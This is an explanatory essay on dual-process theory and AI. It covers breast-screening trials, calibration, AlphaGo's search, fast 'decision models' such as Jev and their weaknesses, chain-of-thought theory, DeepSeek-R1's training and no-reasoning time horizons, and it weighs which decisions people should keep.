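# What kind of thinking AI does, and how to divide decisions between people and AI

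## Fast and slow thinking, how AI models answer, and the parts of a decision

Dual-process theory is the view, common in psychology, that people think either quickly and without effort or slowly and with effort. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the theory to describe how AI systems produce answers and to argue about which decisions people should hand over to AI. Breast cancer screening is a good first example because parts of Sweden have already handed some of the work over.

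Breast cancer kills about 0.7 million women a year, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, and the mammogram, a breast X-ray, is the only screening test proven to lower that number. Traditionally, two radiologists read each one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to either that double reading or a reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored every scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

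The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced this as 12 percent fewer interval cancers, which is true of the count, but chance could easily produce a gap that size (p = 0.41). The trial did establish that the rate with AI was no more than 20 percent higher than without it, the margin set in advance. The more impressive result is sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, which was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without (p = 0.031), with no rise in false alarms. AI also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

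A radiologist looked at every scan, but the software did more than advise. For every woman with a score of 9 or below, the score also determined that no second radiologist would look, which is itself a fairly important decision.

### The bat and the ball

The standard illustration of dual-process theory is a puzzle. Together, a bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat is a dollar more expensive than the ball. What is the price of the ball? Most people immediately think of 10 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs b dollars, then b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents.

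The puzzle comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that the psychologist Shane Frederick put together to test whether people check a tempting first answer. Frederick thought the checking was the whole difficulty, writing that "catching [the] error is tantamount to solving the problem". *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* points out that the questions also require some arithmetic and that scores rise with general cognitive ability, so a low score may reflect weak arithmetic rather than a failure to check the first answer. The test is also now well known, so *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively* used an expanded version, and anyone who tries the original on a language model should assume that its training text included the answer.

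In the terms Daniel Kahneman popularised in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the 10 cents comes from System 1 and the algebra from System 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a handbook for engineers, describes the usual contrast. System 1 is fast, effortless and unconscious, does many things in parallel, and handles tasks such as recognising a face. System 2 is slow, effortful and conscious, works one step at a time, and handles tasks such as long division and tax planning.

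Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, shorten this list of properties. Both had helped to build the theory, and Stanovich had coined the labels "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999, but by 2013 they had stopped using them because the word "system" suggests two separate machines in the brain. They write instead of Type 1 and Type 2 processes, and define each strictly. A Type 1 process is autonomous, meaning that it runs by itself once something triggers it, and it makes little demand on working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are thinking about. A Type 2 process needs working memory. It also lets people keep a supposition separate from what they believe, so that they can ask "what if?" without confusing the two. The other properties, including speed, tend to accompany these processes but are not part of their definitions.

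Accuracy tends to vary with the type of thinking but does not define it. Type 1 includes skills practised until they are automatic, which presumably covers much of what an experienced radiologist sees at a glance. Evans and Stanovich expect such processes to do well in "benign" settings, where familiar cues are reliable, and badly where those cues are missing or someone else has arranged them for profit, as advertisers do.

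Their best evidence comes from tasks that set belief against logic. In one, participants were told that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, then asked whether it follows that some addictive things are not cigarettes. It doesn't, but 71 percent accepted the argument because its conclusion is true. Only 10 percent accepted an equally bad argument with an unbelievable conclusion. When experimenters rush people or make them hold something else in memory, their answers become less logical and more influenced by belief. They shift towards one particular wrong answer, which the theory predicts if people already have a default response. If the extra load simply made the task harder, one would expect more random guessing.

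### Do the features come as a bundle?

The psychologists Keren and Schul objected in 2009 that the features of fast and slow thinking don't always occur together, because a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. Melnikoff and Bargh went further in 2018, arguing that nobody has shown that awareness, efficiency, intention and control fall into two clusters. Their clearest example is the bat-and-ball puzzle, which the essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* quotes at length. No experimenter has found a way to make people's first answer 8 cents or 13 cents, so people don't control the process that produces the answer 10 cents. Yet that answer occurs only to someone who is trying to solve the puzzle, so the process is also intentional, and it combines a feature of fast thinking with a feature of slow thinking.

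The defenders, Evans and Stanovich among them, replied that this criticism attacks a theory they no longer hold. They say dual-process theory needs only one feature to separate the two types of processing, and the other features need not line up with it. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) answered in *The Insidious Number Two* that a feature that correlates with no others predicts nothing, so it can't support a theory. They added that the defenders keep bringing back the bundle of features in their own papers, one of which, from 2017, describes Type 1 processing as fast, autonomous and unconscious in a single sentence.

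The second answer is convincing. The first is too strong against the 2013 version of the theory, which does make predictions, such as the one about memory load. But it makes them by tying working memory to accuracy and speed under stated conditions, so its defenders can't also call the correlations irrelevant. *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, a commentary, concludes that researchers must test each process for each feature, which seems the sensible position. This matters a good deal for AI, where writers often notice one feature, such as speed, and assume the others.

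There is also some disagreement about how the two kinds of thinking meet. In one account they run side by side and compete. In the other, which Kahneman, Evans and Stanovich share, intuition offers a default and deliberation may or may not step in. Often it doesn't, because people who feel sure of a first answer spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where their confidence has nothing to do with their accuracy. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, fold both accounts into one formula for the chance that someone picks option x:

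P(x) = (1 − α) × w(x) / (sum of all w) + α × (1 if x is the best option, 0 if not)

Here w is the gut appeal of an option and α is the probability that deliberation determines the choice. Suppose 10 cents has three times the appeal of 5 cents and α is 0.4. Then the chance of answering 10 cents is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 percent, and the chance of giving the right answer, 5 cents, is 55 percent. The two economists mention that the same formula fits a person who follows a recommended ranking with probability α and otherwise goes with the gut. So a run of good choices may come from someone who thinks hard or from someone who takes good advice, and an observer can't tell which from the choices alone.

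### How a language model answers

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token the computer runs the input through the model's network once. This run is a forward pass, and it yields a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the longer text through again. An answer of 200 tokens therefore takes 200 passes, and the probability of a whole answer y to an input x is a product over all of them:

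p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Within one pass, the computation runs straight from input to output. If a problem needs more steps than one pass allows, the model can write down intermediate steps, which become part of the input for later passes. Engineers call these written steps a chain of thought. On the bat and ball problem, for example, a model with room to write can put down the equation first instead of having to get "5" in a single pass. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, which takes more time but often produces a better answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples of reasoning models.

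Roitman calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they are slow and sequential. The same chapter reports the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's view that deep learning, the technique beneath them, mostly does System 1 work. These views conflict less than they seem to, because System 1 describes a single pass, which is quick and automatic, and System 2 describes a chain of passes, which is slow and goes step by step. Roitman offers the terms as an analogy for sorting software and does not claim that networks think as people do.

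The mammogram software is simpler. It is a convolutional neural network, which picks out patterns in images, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. It turns an image into a score without producing any text in between. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, distinguishes such perceptual tasks from open-ended diagnosis and finds the strongest evidence of benefit in two perceptual tasks, breast screening and colonoscopy. MASAI's good result is a poor guide to what happens when a doctor asks a chatbot for a diagnosis.

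### Calibration

Whatever goes on inside, people who use a score need to know how far to trust it. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Gather all the cases to which it gave a 70 percent chance, and in about 70 percent of them the thing should have happened. In symbols, with f(x) for the stated probability and y = 1 if the event occurs:

P(y = 1 | f(x) = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

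If the event happens in only half of those cases, the model is overconfident. It takes many predictions to tell whether a model is overconfident.

Calibration is not enough. In MASAI's AI group, about 8 women in 1,000 turned out to have cancer, including both the cancers that screening caught and those that surfaced later. Software that gave every woman a risk of 0.8 percent would be well calibrated but useless. A good model must also separate the cases, which it can do even when its probabilities are off. Roitman imagines a spam filter that gives 500 emails a 95 percent chance of being spam when 400 of them are, and another 500 a 5 percent chance when 200 are. The filter sorts quite well, but anyone who took the 5 percent literally would greatly underestimate the spam in the second group.

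Developers can train a model to state its confidence accurately by choosing the right penalty. One such penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the model's stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). If an email has a true 70 percent chance of being spam, a model that states 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The average penalty rises to 0.25 if the model overclaims at 0.9 or hedges at 0.5.

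Language models mostly learn to predict text, and Roitman considers their stated confidence notoriously unreliable. One can instead ask a model the same question many times and count its answers, but estimating an answer's share to within 10 percentage points takes up to 97 runs, and to within one point up to 9,604. Even then, the count measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

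Radiology researchers have begun to work on this. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports on mammogram software that also indicates how reliable its reading is. The software had 93 percent sensitivity and a negative predictive value of 94.6 percent, meaning that 94.6 percent of its all-clears were correct. Neither figure measures calibration, and the second is less impressive than it sounds. With cancer as rare as it was in MASAI, giving everyone an all-clear would be correct more than 99 percent of the time, so the researchers presumably tested the software on scans that included far more cancers.

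### The parts of a decision

A probability is only one part of a decision. People or machines have to gather information, estimate what will happen, weigh the possible outcomes, choose, and act. In screening, the X-ray and the marks on it are part of gathering information, and the risk score is an estimate. Calling a woman back is the choice, and the follow-up examination is the act.

The weighing is easy to overlook because it is usually built into a threshold. If a missed cancer is M times as bad as a needless recall, recalling a woman whose chance of cancer is p makes sense when p × M is greater than 1 − p, or p is above 1 / (M + 1). If M is 50, the threshold is about 2 percent. If M is 200, it is about 0.5 percent, and many more healthy women get an alarming letter. Nobody can work out what M should be from scans, however many they have. Calibration also matters, because if the threshold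 is 2 percent and the software puts a woman's chance of cancer at 1 percent when it is really 3 percent, the clinic won't recall her when it should.

MASAI's rule that only scans scored 10 go to a second radiologist is this kind of threshold. People set it before the software scored any scans, weighing radiologists' time against the chance that a single reader would miss something.

A decision is high-stakes chiefly when a mistake can do severe or irreversible harm. The stakes are higher when the harm falls on someone other than the person deciding, such as a patient, a defendant or a pedestrian. They also depend on how much time there is to correct a mistake. If a spam filter wrongly blocks a message, its owner can repair the damage next week. A missed tumour may keep growing until symptoms or the next screening round reveal it, and if a car fails to detect a pedestrian, someone has a second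 or less to step in. A decision needn't have all of these features to be high-stakes, but the differences affect what a human check can achieve. For example, a second person's review can help a lot when there are days to spare, but very little when there is only half a second.

### Three questions that people run together

How an AI model computes, how its output affects the reader's thinking, and who should make the decision are separate questions, and answering one may not settle the others. Arguments about AI and decisions often go straight from the first question to the third. Some people argue that a person must decide because the model only matches patterns, while others argue that the model can decide because it now reasons.

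How a system computes is a technical matter: one pass or many, with written steps or without. Its role in someone's thinking depends largely on when and how the output arrives. A mark on a scan steers a radiologist's eye before any deliberate thought has begun, whereas a score that appears only after the radiologist has reached a view works more like a second opinion. The network may be identical in both cases. (Some writers think this role deserves a name of its own and call it System 0 or System 3.)

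Who should decide is a separate question that depends only loosely on the technology, as breast screening shows. In the MASAI trial, the software sorted and marked scans. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, researchers tried AI as an extra reader alongside two radiologists, as a replacement for one of them, and alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, replacing one radiologist gave 1.04 times the cancer detection of the usual pair, and AI alone gave 0.98 times. Both met the trial's standard of being no worse than the usual pair by more than a set margin. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a British trial is now enrolling 700,000 women to see whether software can replace the second reader nationally. Choosing among these arrangements depends on evidence about errors, and on judgments about how bad each kind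 of error is and who should answer for it, much more than on whether the software resembles System 1.

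## The view that AI is intuition and people should do the deliberating

Many writers start from the resemblance between trained networks and System 1. They reason that a network does the quick, intuitive part of thinking, so people should do the slow part. The premise is fairly strong, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, and writers who accept the premise disagree about what is left for people to do.

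### Slow to build, quick to answer

Gerras and Hill, two professors at the US Army War College, quote a definition of intuition by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. He defined it as solving a problem or answering a question quickly without being able to describe in detail how you did it. By that definition, which doesn't mention feelings or brains, many neural networks have intuition.

An experienced radiologist who has looked at thousands of scans can spot a suspicious shadow at a glance, but may struggle to explain what makes it suspicious. To build mammogram software, developers show a network many scans with known results, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly after each error. Training takes a lot of time and computing, but the trained network can then score a new scan in a single forward pass. What it has learned is spread across a huge set of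 numbers rather than written down as rules, so the developers can't simply look up the reason for a score.

AI and human intuition also make some similar errors. In *Next Steps in the Fifth Generation Headquarters Concept*, Kalloniatis (2018) describes a Google chatbot from 2015 that could add two and two but answered "seventy-two" when asked for ten minus two. His explanation is that "two plus two equals four" is a common phrase and "ten minus two" is not, so the chatbot got the first sum right for the wrong reason. Today's models can do both sums, but the mistake is a bit like giving the intuitive answer of 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem, because both use a familiar pattern in place of a calculation.

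### AlphaGo's hunches and AlphaGo's search

The usual example of machine intuition is AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. A player has about 250 legal moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every possibility. Strong players rely heavily on a feel for good moves, which is why many people expected computers to take longer to master Go than chess.

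AlphaGo's policy network is a strong example of machine intuition. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the developers trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the move that an expert had played. It got 57 percent right on positions it hadn't seen, against 44.4 percent for the best earlier program, and it took 3 milliseconds per move. The developers then improved a copy of the network by having it play earlier versions of itself. Without looking ahead at all, the improved network won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations before every move.

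But the network alone isn't what beat Lee Sedol. The full program also searches, by following many possible lines of play from the current position. At each step along a line it picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + u(a), where u(a) is proportional to P(a) / (1 + N(a))

Q is the average result so far of the lines searched through that move, P is the probability the policy network gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose two moves have the same Q, and the network gave the first 40 percent and the second 5 percent. If the search has tried the first move nine times and the second never, their bonuses are proportional to 0.40/10 = 0.04 and 0.05/1 = 0.05, so the search tries the second move next. The network's initial estimate therefore guides the search early on and counts for less as evidence accumulates.

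When a line reaches a new position, AlphaGo estimates who is winning in two ways. A second network, the value network, evaluates the position directly, and a very fast, crude player finishes the game to see who wins. AlphaGo played best when it gave the two estimates equal weight. The combined estimate updates Q for every move on the line, and when the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

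This search does much of what people do when they ask "what if?" Kalloniatis says AlphaGo combines pattern learning with the kind of rule-based search that IBM's Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess. AlphaGo is good evidence that a machine can have something like expert intuition, but it gives little support to the view that people must add the deliberation, because the machine did that too.

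Silver and colleagues also found that the slower search worked better when the original policy network suggested moves than when the self-trained one did, even though the self-trained network was stronger on its own. They suspect this is because people play more varied moves, while self-training had concentrated the network on a single best move. If the same is true for people who take advice from AI, the most accurate AI may not be the most useful adviser.

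### From a 2019 lecture to the decision models of 2026

Yoshua Bengio did much to popularize the analogy with a lecture at the NeurIPS conference in December 2019, "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning". In Roitman's summary, Bengio thought that System 2 abilities would need networks designed to reason in steps and combine parts. As the lecture's title suggests, he didn't conclude that people should do the deliberating. A few years later Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning, described language models as a kind of giant external System 1. He thought they were good at recalling roughly suitable answers but bad at planning, and he wanted other programs to check their plans. Both men were describing the technology of their day, and the description fits AI as a whole poorly now that there are reasoning models.

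This view fits one new kind of product rather well. On 14 September 2026 TypeSafe released Jev, which its founder announced as the first "System One Model". A user gives Jev some information and a question with a fixed set of possible answers, and it returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, prefers the name "decision models" and explains that a question can call for a yes or no, a choice from a list, or a rating on a scale. He recommends such models for jobs like spam detection and ranking.

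The main attractions are speed and price. According to *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), Jev answers in 70 to 500 milliseconds, compared with 3 seconds or more for a leading language model, and a million tokens of input cost about 4 cents. Jev can choose the wrong answer from the list, but it can't return one that isn't on the list. Almeida, the founder, writes that Jev "can't hallucinate", which is true only in this sense.

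Other companies copied the idea within weeks, including Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Ferreira's *Jev-like decision models are flooding the AI market* (2026). Technopolis News' *Decision models go mainstream, from Azure to a two-person startup* (2026) reports that in October more than a quarter of the AI requests passing through Vercel, a service that directs requests to different models, went to decision models. Software now makes many small choices with something close to pure machine intuition, so it matters how close the resemblance is.

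### How decision models go wrong

A System 1 model can answer puzzles like the bat and the ball in one step without falling for the tempting wrong answer. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, gave Jev 150 such puzzles, each with four possible answers, and it chose correctly on 99 percent. People got 38 percent right, but they had to come up with the answers themselves, which is harder than checking four. The puzzles have also been public since 2023, so Jev may have seen them in training.

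Jev did far worse when the right choice depended on predicting something. In one game it had to choose a row of a payoff table while a rational opponent chose a column. One column was best for the opponent whatever Jev did. Against that column, row B would give Jev 83 points and row C only 62. But row C had a higher average across all the columns, and Jev gave it a probability of 79 percent. Jev was right in only 33 percent of games where the averages were misleading in this way, no better than guessing among the three rows.

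Yet Jev could do each step separately. It predicted the opponent's move correctly 90 percent of the time when the experimenters asked only for that, and it chose the right row 98 percent of the time when they told it the move. Asking for the prediction first and then including it in a second question raised accuracy in the misleading games from 33 to 94 percent. A few lines of code supplied the intermediate step Jev had lacked, without any help from a person.

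Hou (2026), in *S1CogBench*, tested Jev and several other models on 24 tasks from psychology and found some weaknesses that matter more for real decisions. In a card-sorting task, the sorting rule changes without warning and the player has to detect this from feedback. Jev was right 28.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. In another task, models could uncover hidden rewards without penalty before a program picked the best route based on what they had seen. Uncovering everything earned 17.55 points on average. Jev stopped after about three looks and earned 8.21, and three other decision models never looked and earned nothing. The option to stop always came first in the list, which may explain some of this. Jev also did well on some tasks, scoring 89.5 percent on one that requires learning from repeated examples and remembering them. But most decisions involve gathering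 information, and these models are bad at detecting when they need more.

They are also easy to steer. A nudge is a design feature that influences a choice without removing any of the options. Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Decision Models*, had three decision models buy groceries in a simulated online shop, choosing between two products in each of six categories. When the shop had already selected one of the two, the models kept it in 97.5 to 99.9 percent of cases. When one product carried a label about high customer satisfaction instead, they bought it in 75 to 96 percent of cases. Without a nudge the figure was 47 to 49 percent. (Each product was the target in half of the runs, so the figure would have been close to 50 whatever the models preferred.)

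Psychologists usually say that preselected options influence automatic thinking and that information about other customers influences reflection. The decision models responded more to preselection, as the System 1 description would predict. In an earlier version of the experiment, language models that reasoned at length showed the opposite pattern. They kept the preselected product 86 percent of the time and followed the label about other customers 98 percent of the time. This suggests the description may be right, but the two experiments differed slightly in their software and instructions. Another possible explanation is that a model treats a preselected product as a step already completed. Either way, whoever designs the form strongly influences the decision. That's tolerable for groceries, but it would be alarming in a hospital system that opened each record with "no follow-up" already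 selected.

The order of the options also affects the models' decisions. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports that shuffling the options makes many correct decisions wrong, considerably more than asking again in the same order does. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Jev scored 9 to 20 percentage points below leading language models when it had to verify that an answer was correct, rather than say which of two answers seemed better.

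All of this supports a slower check on a decision model's output. It doesn't tell us that a person should do the checking.

### What is left for people?

Kalloniatis, who works for Australia's defence department, ran into this difficulty when he tried to design a military headquarters around the analogy. He gave pattern-finding AI to the operations staff, who have to decide quickly, and rule-based AI to the planners, who have time to deliberate. Critics suggested that the analogy might support the reverse, because each group would then get the kind of thinking it lacked. He didn't really refute them, but proposed that the military plan itself should become software, with planners supplying its logic and operations staff supplying data.

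INSEAD Knowledge's *Leave Intuition to the Machines*, an article for managers from a business school, takes both kinds of thinking away from people. Machine learning has intuition, it argues, and ordinary computing already beats people at logic, so what remains is to switch between the two. A manager choosing an investment might have a language model draw up a shortlist, use rule-based software to rank it, and then notice that the shortlist or the ranking rules were faulty and start again. The article calls this switching "System 3". (The researchers Shaw and Nave use the same name for something else, namely AI that a person can consult, follow or override.)

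The article concedes that people's advantage at switching may not last, but offers no evidence that they have one now. *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, by Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, describes a system in which a separate module chooses between a fast solver and a slow one. When navigating a small artificial world, the system made better decisions than either solver alone and used fewer resources. That task is much easier than running a company, but developers also use decision models to choose which AI model should handle a request, so machines already do a good deal of this switching. Noticing that the question itself is wrong seems a better candidate for a human job, and the article would have been stronger if it had concentrated on that.

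A rival proposal leaves intuition with people and uses AI to strengthen it. It concerns the senior commanders who advise governments on whether to use force. They rely on intuition, especially when time is short, and US Army guidance lets them have their staff develop just one plan if there is no time to compare several. AI could rank possible plans by terrain, weather and available forces, draw diagrams that help a commander picture the situation, and use wearable sensors to warn of exhaustion, but the commander would still decide. The proposal describes possible benefits without recommending going ahead, and it also lists risks such as overreliance and the loss of skills.

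The warning about exhaustion seems the easiest of these to defend, because it protects the commander's judgment without replacing any of it. Ranking the plans is more doubtful, because an officer who always starts from a machine's shortlist gets less practice at working out what the options are, and that practice is presumably how officers acquire good intuition.

Gerras and Hill reject human intuition as a reason to keep people in charge. They think the US policy of keeping "a human in the loop" rests on a belief that human intuition is superior, and they distinguish three versions of that belief. The first is that humans have spiritual access to the truth, which no experiment could test. The second is that gut feelings can be trusted because evolution shaped them, but it shaped them for a very different world, and an AI needn't work like a brain to get good results. The third, which they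 take most seriously, is that experts learn from experience.

The evidence on expert intuition is mixed. The psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters, nurses and pilots and found that they often make good decisions within seconds. They match the scene to one they remember, check whether what worked then would work now, and consider another option only if it wouldn't. But when Paul Meehl compared the predictions of clinical psychologists and other professionals with those of simple statistical formulas, the formulas did as well or better. Gerras and Hill conclude that human superiority is a hypothesis to test. They want the United States to develop AI on the assumption that human intuition has no built-in advantage, though they don't say that machines already judge better in war.

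### When intuition deserves trust

Klein admired expert intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its errors. In 2009 the two tried to work out where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* concludes that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and when the person has had a proper chance to learn those regularities through practice with prompt, clear feedback.

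They were writing about people, but the conditions apply to networks for much the same reason. A network can't learn a pattern that doesn't exist, or one that its training examples don't reveal. Go meets both conditions, since its rules never change and every game ends with a clear winner.

A model that reads mammograms meets these conditions fairly well. Tumours look similar enough from one woman to the next for experts to recognise them, although a new type of scanner or a different population can make what a model has learned less reliable. Feedback is good when the clinic recalls a woman, because further tests show whether she has cancer. It's much slower after an all-clear, and a busy radiologist may never hear about a tumour they missed. Developers can wait, match old scans to later diagnoses, and train a model on thousands of these delayed answers at once, so the model may get better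 feedback than the radiologist does. But a network doesn't keep learning from each case by itself, so someone has to keep collecting results after a clinic starts using it.

A model that advises on whether to go to war fails both conditions. Wars are few and differ greatly, and the enemy tries to hide or fake the cues the model would rely on. The feedback is even worse, because if a government attacks, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had waited. The games that Jev lost are also relevant, because a decision to use force depends on how an opponent will respond. A model could predict that response separately, as Jev did, but Jev's opponent was rational and the opponent's payoffs were printed in a table.

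Gerras and Hill apply the same conditions to human commanders, and they're right that war gives officers few chances to develop reliable intuition. They then suggest that AI has an advantage because it can survive its mistakes and learn from them. This is unconvincing when the mistake is starting a war, because surviving helps only if there are enough later cases to learn from. Meehl's formulas also needed many past cases with known results.

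AlphaGo's developers ran into a mild version of this problem. When they trained the value network on complete games between people, it memorised the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions differ by a single stone and share one result, so the network had far fewer independent examples than positions. The developers solved this by having the program play 30 million new games against itself and training the network on one position from each, after which the two errors were almost equal. A war also produces a lot of data but only one outcome, and an army can't fight millions more wars to collect training data. It can simulate them, but then the model learns whatever the simulator's designers assumed about the enemy.

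Some of the smaller questions do meet the conditions. Forecasters learn by the next day whether they were right about the weather, and analysts can often check software's count of the tanks in a satellite image. But a decision to go to war often depends on whether a rival government will back down, and that question does not meet the conditions. Neither a general's gut feeling nor a model's score deserves much trust on it, even when confidence is high.

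## The view that AI now deliberates as well

The rule that people should do the slow thinking rests partly on the belief that machines can't do it. That belief was reasonable for language models in 2022, but reasoning models have since made it false for a large class of problems. These models have some odd weaknesses, and one that deliberates well about mathematics may not deliberate well about people.

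### Why it helps to write the steps down

A forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers. Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, has 64. Each layer can do many computations at once, but it can only build on the results of earlier layers. This limits how many steps can depend on one another within one pass, however long the question is.

To work out where five cups in a row end up after a series of rearrangements, you have to combine all the rearrangements in the right order. A model can do this in one pass if the series is short, but a long enough series needs more layers than the model has. If the model can write, it can apply one rearrangement, write down the new order of the cups, and apply the next rearrangement to what it has written. Each pass then has little to do, and the length of the calculation depends on how much the model writes.

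*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a network of fixed depth, given T written steps, can solve any problem that a circuit of T simple logic gates can solve. Without those steps, it can solve only a much smaller class of problems, roughly those that can be solved in a few rounds of parallel work. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a chain adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and considerably more if it grows in proportion to the input's length. For an input of 1,000 items, that is roughly 10 steps versus 1,000.

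Experimental results match the theory. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) used a formal version of the cups problem. Small networks that wrote out their steps answered correctly at every list length, but did no better than chance when the experimenters erased the steps. Openly available reasoning models were also reduced to guessing without their chains, and a capped chain helped less as the list grew.

Many problems don't need written steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) predicts that written steps should make no difference, or do some harm, where one pass is already enough, because the extra text adds noise. Spotting a tumour on a scan is probably one of these problems, since it means weighing many cues at once rather than following a long argument.

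### Training a model to use the steps

Room to write isn't much use unless the model writes something helpful. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 achieved this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it what to write. They started from DeepSeek-V3, a model that had learned to predict text. The training program gives the model a problem with a known answer, collects a group of attempts, and scores each by fixed rules, such as whether the answer matches or the code runs. It then compares each attempt's reward r with the rest of its group:

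A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. Each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then adjusts the network to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. This reinforces everything the model wrote in the right attempts, including any steps that didn't help.

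According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), no one wrote example reasoning for the first version, R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how R1-Zero's responses grew longer and more accurate during training, and how it began to reconsider what it had written, often after a word like "wait" or "alternatively". The developers didn't reward rechecking itself. It presumably spread because attempts that included it were more likely to reach the right answer.

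R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers addressed this by collecting thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-sounding style, then rewarding the model for sticking to one language as well as for being right. R1's reasoning therefore looks tidy to users partly because the developers trained the model to present it that way.

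### Trick questions from GPT-1 to GPT-4

Models began to benefit from writing out steps before developers trained them this way. For *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) wrote 150 new puzzles in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test. They gave the puzzles to a series of OpenAI models, and a subset to about 450 people.

| Who answered | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
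|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (the davinci-003 version) | 5% | 80% |
| The same model, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4, told to answer briefly without explaining | 88% | 10% |

The earliest models mostly gave answers that made no sense. The larger GPT-3 models could interpret the questions well enough to give the tempting wrong answer, and did so more often than people. ChatGPT, released later, wrote out its reasoning without being prompted to and mostly avoided this error.

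Hagendorff and his colleagues compared the text a model writes to a notepad. In an interview for *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023), Kosinski said that language models "do not have internal reasoning loops" and can only intuit the next word. That is a fair description of a single pass, but a model that writes out its reasoning can loop by using that text in later passes.

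The last row of the table, however, shows that ChatGPT-4 lost only a few points when it had to answer at once, so it hardly needed the notepad. The older GPT-3 could also learn to do without it. Its score on puzzles like the bat and ball rose from 0 to about 78 percent after it saw 30 examples with their solutions. A right answer on a reflection test therefore doesn't show whether a model deliberated, just as it doesn't show whether a person did if they had seen the puzzle before.

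### Fast and slow ability in human minutes

A better way to compare the two abilities is to forbid written reasoning and see how hard a question the model can still answer. The June 2026 paper *Think Fast* did this with 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that included maths, coding and general knowledge. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, summarises the results.

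Their measure is the time horizon. They estimate how long each question takes a typical person with a calculator, pencil and paper, then fit a curve for the model's chance of success on a question that takes a person time t:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log t))

Here a and b are parameters fitted separately for each model. The horizon is the t at which the chance is 50 percent, where log t = a/b. For GPT-5.5 it is about three minutes, which means that when the model answers straight away, it gets about half right of the questions that take a person three minutes.

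This horizon has doubled about every 373 days, with a 95 percent interval of 167 to 691 days. The evaluation organisation METR found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks when models could write out their reasoning. If both rates held for four years, the horizon would grow about 15-fold without written reasoning and about 260-fold with it. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Ward and his co-authors attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning.

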